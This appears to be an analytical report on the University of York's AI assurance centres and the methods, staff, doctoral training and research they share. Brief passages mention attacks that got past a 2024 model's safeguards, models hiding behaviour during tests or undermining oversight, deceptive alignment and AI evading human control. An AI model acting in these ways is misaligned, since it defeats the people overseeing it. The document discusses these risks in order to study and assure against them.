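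Other teams had consulted users or analysed how people and machines might interact dangerously, but most teams didn't take a human-centred approach to safety. One team called its framework "human-centred" because it predicted how drivers would take over from a car, though the team hadn't studied the wider setting. A fruit-picking project had listed hazards and scored their severity, but Preston and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had considered the whole system, so it might have missed some hazards. They also thought the sepsis team could have looked more widely at several stages of AMLAS.

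This is good evidence that technical teams often leave the workplace out, even in a programme set up to study assurance, but weaker evidence that the omission made anything dangerous. Preston and colleagues reviewed the projects afterwards, didn't identify a specific hazard that a team had missed, and were arguing for a new human-centred framework. Their conclusion is still plausible, because testing the model alone can't reveal the prescription problem.

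### How far does this reach general-purpose models?

York's methods depend on knowing what a system is for and where people will use it. The developers of a large language model often can't specify either, because users may ask it for anything from a poem to a medical diagnosis.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call York's kind of work "downstream" safety because it concerns a system in use. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs to limit its force around frail residents. In a factory, the most important protection may be a way to turn off the robot's autonomy before maintenance. "Upstream" safety concerns the model itself. Developers test it for dangerous capabilities, ask experts to attack it (red teaming) and add safeguards.

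McDermid and colleagues want upstream findings to inform downstream analysis. For example, if a model is known to do badly on unfamiliar data, engineers could ask whether a car trained on French roads would misread German signs and take a dangerous path. They admit this approach is still speculative for general-purpose models.

The BIG paper also contrasts two standards of evidence. Safety engineers may aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million hours, while attempts to get round a model's safeguards had success rates in the tens of percent. Whether such a rate is acceptable depends on what the model can do and who is using it. The paper's example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic. American government testers found that such attacks could get it to help with potentially harmful requests. The model is now old, but the reason for adding other protections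 still applies.

The BIG argument's top claim about a general-purpose model is that its capabilities don't cause unacceptable outcomes. For each dangerous capability, the team argues either that the model can't cause such an outcome or that controls reduce the risk. One possible control is supervision by a "credible" AI advisor. McDermid and colleagues had called such supervision "highly questionable", because two models trained on similar data might make the same mistake. The BIG pattern still allows it but requires the team to define "credible", which doesn't remove the problem.

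Habli and colleagues also argue that a general-purpose model can't cause harm on its own. Someone who used one to make a biological weapon would still need intent and resources. The argument is convincing for a model that only answers questions, but much less so for one that acts by itself. Google DeepMind's safety framework, which McDermid and colleagues discuss, includes a threshold for models that can acquire resources to run more copies of themselves.

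The BIG paper partly accepts this concern. It describes hiding behaviour during tests and undermining oversight as worrying in any context, and says developers should ensure, with high confidence, that models do neither. But York's pattern for general-purpose models is only a sketch, without detailed guidance like that in AMLAS on how to produce the evidence. The approach therefore works best once a company has put a model into a product with a definite use, such as planning a ship's voyages.

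### Is existential risk a distraction?

Habli defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Somebody must therefore decide which risks are acceptable, and he wants the people affected to take part. In discussing which harms the term should cover, Habli and McDermid (2024), in *AI Safety*, favoured concentrating on physical, psychological and environmental harm, and treating problems such as bias and misinformation as possible causes of it. None of their six example scenarios involved people losing control of an AI.

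Asked about the future of AI in an interview on the University of York's page *Meet Dr Jennifer Chubb* (June 2024), Habli said that billionaires and politicians might "eventually get bored of the existential risk narrative", and that people could then concentrate on achieving AI's benefits and reducing its harms. In his paper on the meaning of AI safety, he criticised an "unhealthy fixation on existential threats", but also people who deliberately play down real and pressing dangers. He accepted that uncontrolled use of powerful models could be catastrophic.

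There is a good case for his priorities. AI has already hurt people, as when an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, and engineers have methods for preventing many such accidents. The chance that AI will end humanity is much harder to estimate, and attention to it may take effort away from protecting patients and pedestrians.

People who worry about existential risk fear that general-purpose models may come to evade human control. They could accept Habli's definition and still hold this view, since extinction is a harm. He also describes risk as likelihood multiplied by severity, so even a small chance of extinction could be a very large risk. Safety engineering has often learnt from disasters. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases after the Windscale fire of 1957, and its offshore oil industry did so after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. But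 nobody would be left to learn from human extinction, so the precautions would have to come first, while the evidence was still incomplete.

This is a strong reply. Present harms deserve attention, but they don't make a larger catastrophe less likely, and Habli didn't estimate how likely one is in either the interview or the paper.

Habli had hoped that interest in safety cases for the most advanced models would fade, but in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) he notes that they have become more prominent in developers' policies and international research agendas. He finds significant limitations in the safety cases of alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend. He also offers his own case study on deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and on models that could help to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear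 weapons.

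## What do the centres share in people and teaching?

Four of the eleven investigators on the 2023 SAINTS proposal also hold posts at the CfAA, including the directors of both centres. The other seven include a lawyer, a philosopher, a sociologist and a health economist, so SAINTS covers more disciplines than the CfAA. The table compares the SAINTS team listed by UKRI with the CfAA staff listed on the University of York's *Our team* page in August 2026. Most of the SAINTS roles come from staff interviews in the University of York's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS* and *Meet Professor Richard Wilson*.

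| Investigator | Field | Role in SAINTS | Post at the CfAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim Habli | Safety engineering | Director | Research director |
| Ana MacIntosh | Research management | Director of operations, partnerships lead | Director of strategic programmes |
| John McDermid | Safety engineering | Investigator | Centre director |
| Colin Paterson | Safety of machine learning | Training co-lead | Member of the academic team |
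| Richard Wilson | Artificial intelligence | AI lead | None listed |
| Ioanna Iacovides | Human-computer interaction | Research lead | None listed |
| Phillip Morgan | Law | Law lead | None listed |
| Thomas Stoneham | Philosophy | Investigator | None listed |
| Zoe Porter | Ethics of AI | Investigator | None listed |
| Jennifer Chubb | Sociology | Responsible AI lead | None listed |
| Cynthia Iglesias Urrutia | Health economics | Health sciences lead; equality, diversity and inclusion lead | None listed |

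Four out of eleven isn't a large overlap, but these four have a lot of influence. MacIntosh is responsible for outside partnerships at both centres, so a company approaching either one might well deal with her. Her CfAA biography lists SAINTS's value as £16.2 million, which is well above an even share of UKRI's money and so probably includes contributions from partners.

Laura Fearnley is a fifth person the centres share. She wasn't on the 2023 proposal, but by August 2025 she was research co-lead for SAINTS and part of its core management team, according to the University of York's *Meet Dr Laura Fearnley* (2025). She is also a research associate at the CfAA. Fearnley is a moral philosopher, and in 2025 she was studying when developers can responsibly use synthetic data, which can protect people's privacy but carries its own risks.

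The CfAA also includes people who aren't engineers. Besides Fearnley, it has Mark Sujan, a specialist in human factors (how people work with equipment and with each other), and Nathan Hughes, who trained in psychology. But it lists no lawyer, sociologist or health economist. People in those fields may ask questions that a safety engineer wouldn't. Morgan, for example, studies what happens to compensation law when an AI replaces a human worker. Chubb, asked about AI in areas that don't yet use it, replied, "can we pause and ask if we need to use it at all?" An engineer writing a safety case may not ask this, having usually been told that somebody wants the system.

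York's engineers, lawyers and ethicists were working together well before SAINTS. Habli, McDermid, Morgan and Porter wrote *Mind the Gaps*, a 2020 paper on the engineering, ethical and legal sides of assuring autonomous systems, with two others. One of them, Simon Burton, now holds the CfAA's chair of systems safety.

### Who brings which method?

Five of AMLAS's six authors are on the CfAA's staff page, but only Habli and Paterson were on the SAINTS proposal. Richard Hawkins, who is first author on AMLAS and the revised SACE guidance, works for the CfAA and wasn't on the SAINTS team.

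Paterson is the most important link for teaching, because he designs the SAINTS training. In his interview he also said he was working with colleagues at the Institute for Safe Autonomy on a robotics platform to test how well York's guidance works in practice and help outside organisations use it. The platform could be very useful, since York has published much more guidance than evidence of what happens when people follow it.

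The ethics assurance argument came to SAINTS through Porter and Habli, who both worked on the argument pattern and on the case for Dora, the voice assistant that telephones patients. Porter is not on the CfAA's current staff page, and may never have been, so the founding team's main ethics author is now listed only with SAINTS. But the CfAA is also connected to the Dora case through Ernest Lim, a co-author of the case. He is a CfAA doctoral student, an NHS eye surgeon and the head of the science team at Ufonia, which makes Dora.

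### What do SAINTS students do?

A SAINTS doctorate takes four years full-time or eight years part-time. York planned to admit about 12 students each September for five years, or 60 in all, and the first 11 started in September 2024. Applications for 2026 entry have closed, and York planned to open the competition for 2027 in November or December 2026, according to the University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)*. If the second and third cohorts each had the planned 12 students, SAINTS would have admitted about 35 by late 2026.

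York has made its PhD places more attractive to British applicants. For 2026 entry, students who qualify for home fees were to get £31,000 a year tax-free under a government-backed pilot, while international students were to get £21,000 (the University of York's *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence*).

SAINTS applicants don't need a degree in computer science, a research proposal or a supervisor. Those who can't program attend a "boot camp" before the course starts. York settles each student's project after making the offer. The choice depends partly on the supervisory team and on the available data and case studies, according to the University of York's *SAINTS CDT* page of frequently asked questions. This gives staff more influence over what students work on than they would have if applicants brought their own proposals.

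Taught courses take up much of the first six months, with group and individual assessments. Paterson wants these modules to help students from different disciplines "speak the same language". For example, a lawyer who says that a driverless car was at fault may mean that somebody owes compensation, while a programmer may only mean that there is a bug.

After that, students spend more time on team research and their own topics, although some teaching continues. Each student writes an 80,000-word thesis. Chubb coordinates training in responsible AI and helps students write a plan for doing their own research responsibly. Students also reflect on this after their placements.

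York calls the placements "research exchanges". SAINTS has more than thirty partners, including companies, regulators, government bodies and charities. These partners can offer students time in a workplace, real data and case studies, and some expect to offer jobs afterwards. One partner, NATS, handles about 2.5 million flights a year through UK and North Atlantic airspace. Sarah Dow, who manages research capability there, said NATS would need to develop and assure AI for its safety-critical systems. NATS had already run joint projects with York for about five years, including a prototype in which AI worked alongside air traffic controllers.

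Placements should make the research more realistic, because a student can't learn much about a control room from a dataset. They may also make some conclusions harder to write, because a student who hopes to work for a partner has a reason to criticise its system less. UKRI's summary of the proposal mentions safety regulators as well as companies, and time with a regulator could give a student a more sceptical view.

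### Do the students learn York's methods?

SAINTS students probably learn something about AMLAS, but York hasn't said so in its published descriptions of the course. In its advert for 2026 entry, York promised taught courses on the technical, legal, ethical and societal foundations of the students' research. It didn't name any of its own methods in the advert, on the main programme page or on the SAINTS home page.

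Lloyd's Register Foundation made the most direct statement in 2023, when it said the graduates would build on AMLAS and SACE. But the Foundation had funded the programme that produced both methods, and it was describing a plan almost a year before the first students arrived. Its statement is good evidence of what the founders intended but does little to show what anyone teaches.

York's reading list for applicants is more specific. It has twelve academic papers, followed by some legal and policy documents. Six of the twelve have York authors:

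- the AMLAS guidance
- the ethics case for Dora
- a paper on designing machine learning for sepsis treatment with safety in mind
- a survey by Paterson and others of how to assure machine learning at each stage of its life
- *Mind the Gaps*
- a short paper on accountability and safety when hospitals use AI

The other six come from elsewhere and include two well-known research agendas for machine learning safety, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei and others (2016) and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* by Hendrycks and others (2021). So York introduces applicants to a tradition other than its own, one where researchers mostly study how to make models behave well rather than how to argue that a particular product is safe.

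SACE isn't on the reading list. It can't have been left off for being too new, because the list includes later work. I wouldn't expect a beginner's list to cover everything, and the University of York tells applicants that none of the reading is essential. The list shows what the staff think is a good introduction, not that students have to build, or even read, an AMLAS argument.

Paterson's job is better evidence than the list. Someone who helped write AMLAS, and who is now building robots to test York's guidance, would be unlikely to leave AMLAS out of a course on AI safety. The case for SACE is weaker, although a course that covered the safety of one component would naturally go on to cover the whole system. A module handbook would settle this, as would an assignment in which students had to fill in one of the argument patterns.

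The research themes suggest that York wants students to work on problems its methods leave out. York asks applicants how their interests fit with two themes. The first, lifelong safety, includes safe retraining, systems that keep learning, monitoring and "dynamic" safety cases, which change with the system. The second, increasingly autonomous AI, covers handovers between people and machines, human oversight and explanations of what an AI has done. AMLAS and SACE are weakest on systems that learn in use, and the SACE guidance describes the problem of safe handovers without solving it. Students would probably need to know the methods fairly well to work on these gaps.

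The CfAA also teaches, so an engineer could study assurance at York without joining SAINTS. Mark Nicholson, a member of the CfAA's academic team, developed a master's module at York on the safety assurance of robotics and autonomous systems. He also leads short courses on autonomous systems and machine learning for organisations including the NHS and BAE Systems.

### What have the two centres produced together?

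The clearest joint project is on the safety of autonomous ship navigation. DNV, the ship classification society, announced the £750,000 project with the CfAA in 2025. The researchers are to develop safety case patterns, and the project supports two SAINTS studentships, which gives two students a direct reason to use York's kind of argument. DNV could also use a good pattern, because classification societies check ships against technical rules. The patterns will be better evidence than the announcement, because readers will be able to check whether they build on AMLAS, SACE or the BIG argument.

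Josh Hunter, a doctoral student at the CfAA, took a York method further in *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025), written with McDermid, Burton and others. The paper applies part of SACRED, the method for autonomous trains that draws on SACE. McDermid, a SAINTS investigator, is the paper's link to that centre.

The researchers argued that a train doesn't need to recognise everything it might see on any railway. Its route is mostly fixed, so it can switch from cruising to approaching a station when it detects a "milestone" such as a platform edge. General-purpose data may also be inadequate. At 125 mph a train covers about 55 metres a second, and a driver should be able to see a signal for four to eight seconds before passing it, or from 220 to 440 metres away. When the researchers trained a detector on a public railway dataset and tested it on British signals from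 400 metres, it didn't find them.

They then used a train simulator to test whether knowing the train's current task helps to predict the right use of power and brakes. For each possible control input, their model calculated

score(input) = P(input) × ∏ P(reading | input)^weight

and chose the input with the highest score. The readings include speed, speed limit and acceleration, and the symbol ∏ means that the model multiplies their probabilities together. In an ordinary model of this kind, called naive Bayes, every weight is 1. A railway professional instead set different weights for each task. While the train was cruising, speed had a weight of 1.5 and acceleration only 0.1. A probability of 0.5 would then count as about 0.35 for speed but 0.93 for acceleration, so an unlikely speed would lower the score a lot and an unlikely acceleration would hardly matter.

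Across 25 simulated runs into Newcastle, the ordinary model predicted the input correctly 65–75% of the time while cruising. The weighted model managed about 80%, or about 90% when it was also given the previous input. For a check on the engine's state, however, the weights alone reduced accuracy from about 65% to 60%. The researchers also tuned the weights for the best results, which may overstate the model's accuracy, and the simulator always supplied the train's exact position. A real train would have to find its milestones by itself, which the researchers said remained difficult. The paper makes one part of SACRED more concrete, but it doesn't show that a train driven this way would be safe.

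SAINTS research also covers the most capable general-purpose AI models. Shaun Feakins, probably one of its doctoral students, is first author on the 2026 paper about safety cases for these models, written with Habli and Morgan. All three listed SAINTS as their affiliation and none listed the CfAA, although Habli is the CfAA's research director. Counting joint papers by affiliation alone would miss this kind of overlap.

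Their main complaint is that alignment researchers borrowed the safety case from engineering but left out much of what makes it work. In one influential framework, by Clymer and others, developers argue that a finished model is safe to release for a certain period. Feakins and his co-authors reply that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that passing tests is only part of the argument for its safety. For an AI model, such decisions could include changing the training to limit what it learns about weapons, or considering early whether a new design would make its reasoning harder to read.

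They also found a published argument that used test evidence to directly support the claim that a model posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence was enough. They disagreed with a suggestion that a developer's organisation and culture matter mainly for less capable models, and think these probably matter more as models become more powerful.

These are good criticisms, especially the one about missing reasoning. The comparison with aircraft is less convincing. Aircraft engineers can usually explain how a design decision makes a wing stronger, whereas developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect a large model. They may therefore learn more from testing the finished model than from the history of how they built it, which is a reason to put more weight on tests than an aircraft engineer would, though not to ignore the history.

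The paper applies York's general approach to other people's safety cases and doesn't test AMLAS or SACE. A student who wanted to test either would be in a slightly awkward position, because the director of SAINTS and the person who designs the training both helped to write AMLAS. Academics often supervise criticism of their own work, and some do it well, but there is still a good case for more tests by outsiders.

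York's doctoral research on assurance also extends beyond SAINTS. The University of York lists 13 research students at the CfAA, including Hunter and Lim, and describes none of them as a SAINTS student. Hasan Bin Firoz has funding from a different doctoral centre, for safe, ethical and secure computing. Jane Fenn has worked at BAE Systems since 1989 and studies part-time with the company's support. She researches how a safety case should change when a system moves from design into operation, which would fit SAINTS's theme of lifelong safety.
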